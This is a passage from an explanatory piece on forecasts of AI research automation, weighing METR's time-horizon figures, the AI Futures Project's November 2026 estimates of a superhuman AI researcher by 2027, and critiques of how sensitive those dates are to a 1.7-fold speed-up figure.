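Applying the conversion to growth rates is even riskier. If the index rises 1.9 times as fast and the rule holds, a four-month doubling time falls to 2.1 months, and a work year is about 12 months away instead of 20. METR's reported doubling time on TH2 was 3.6 months. The two figures cover different models and perhaps different periods. Dividing 3.6 by 1.9 could also count some of the speed-up twice, because models from after October 2025 may already have shortened the TH2 doubling time.

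### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. (Taking 80% of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same number.) The *AI 2027* scenario reaches that level about five months later, so it is now behind reality on this measure, though it had been ahead on most measures.

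Each of the forecasters now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They reached their estimates by several routes:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
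| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Apart from the full model, none of these methods starts from METR's time horizon. The dates are close together but not independent, because several of the methods use Anthropic's figures about itself and the February date depends on METR's 80% figure.

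The February date also relies on a small and unusual set of runs from a model that had just missed badly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%, and the February date comes only from runs that matched that speed-up. Lifland and colleagues suspect that something in the model is wrong, but they couldn't reach strong conclusions about what. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, gave later dates because growth was then slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

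They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks their estimates go somewhat too far. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

The February 2027 date depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. If Ord is right about the total and METR is right about AI's share, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. With METR's total and the 44% share from the example above, the factor is about 1.4. Either would be much less surprising under the group's August model, and matching the model's runs to either one would probably give a later date.
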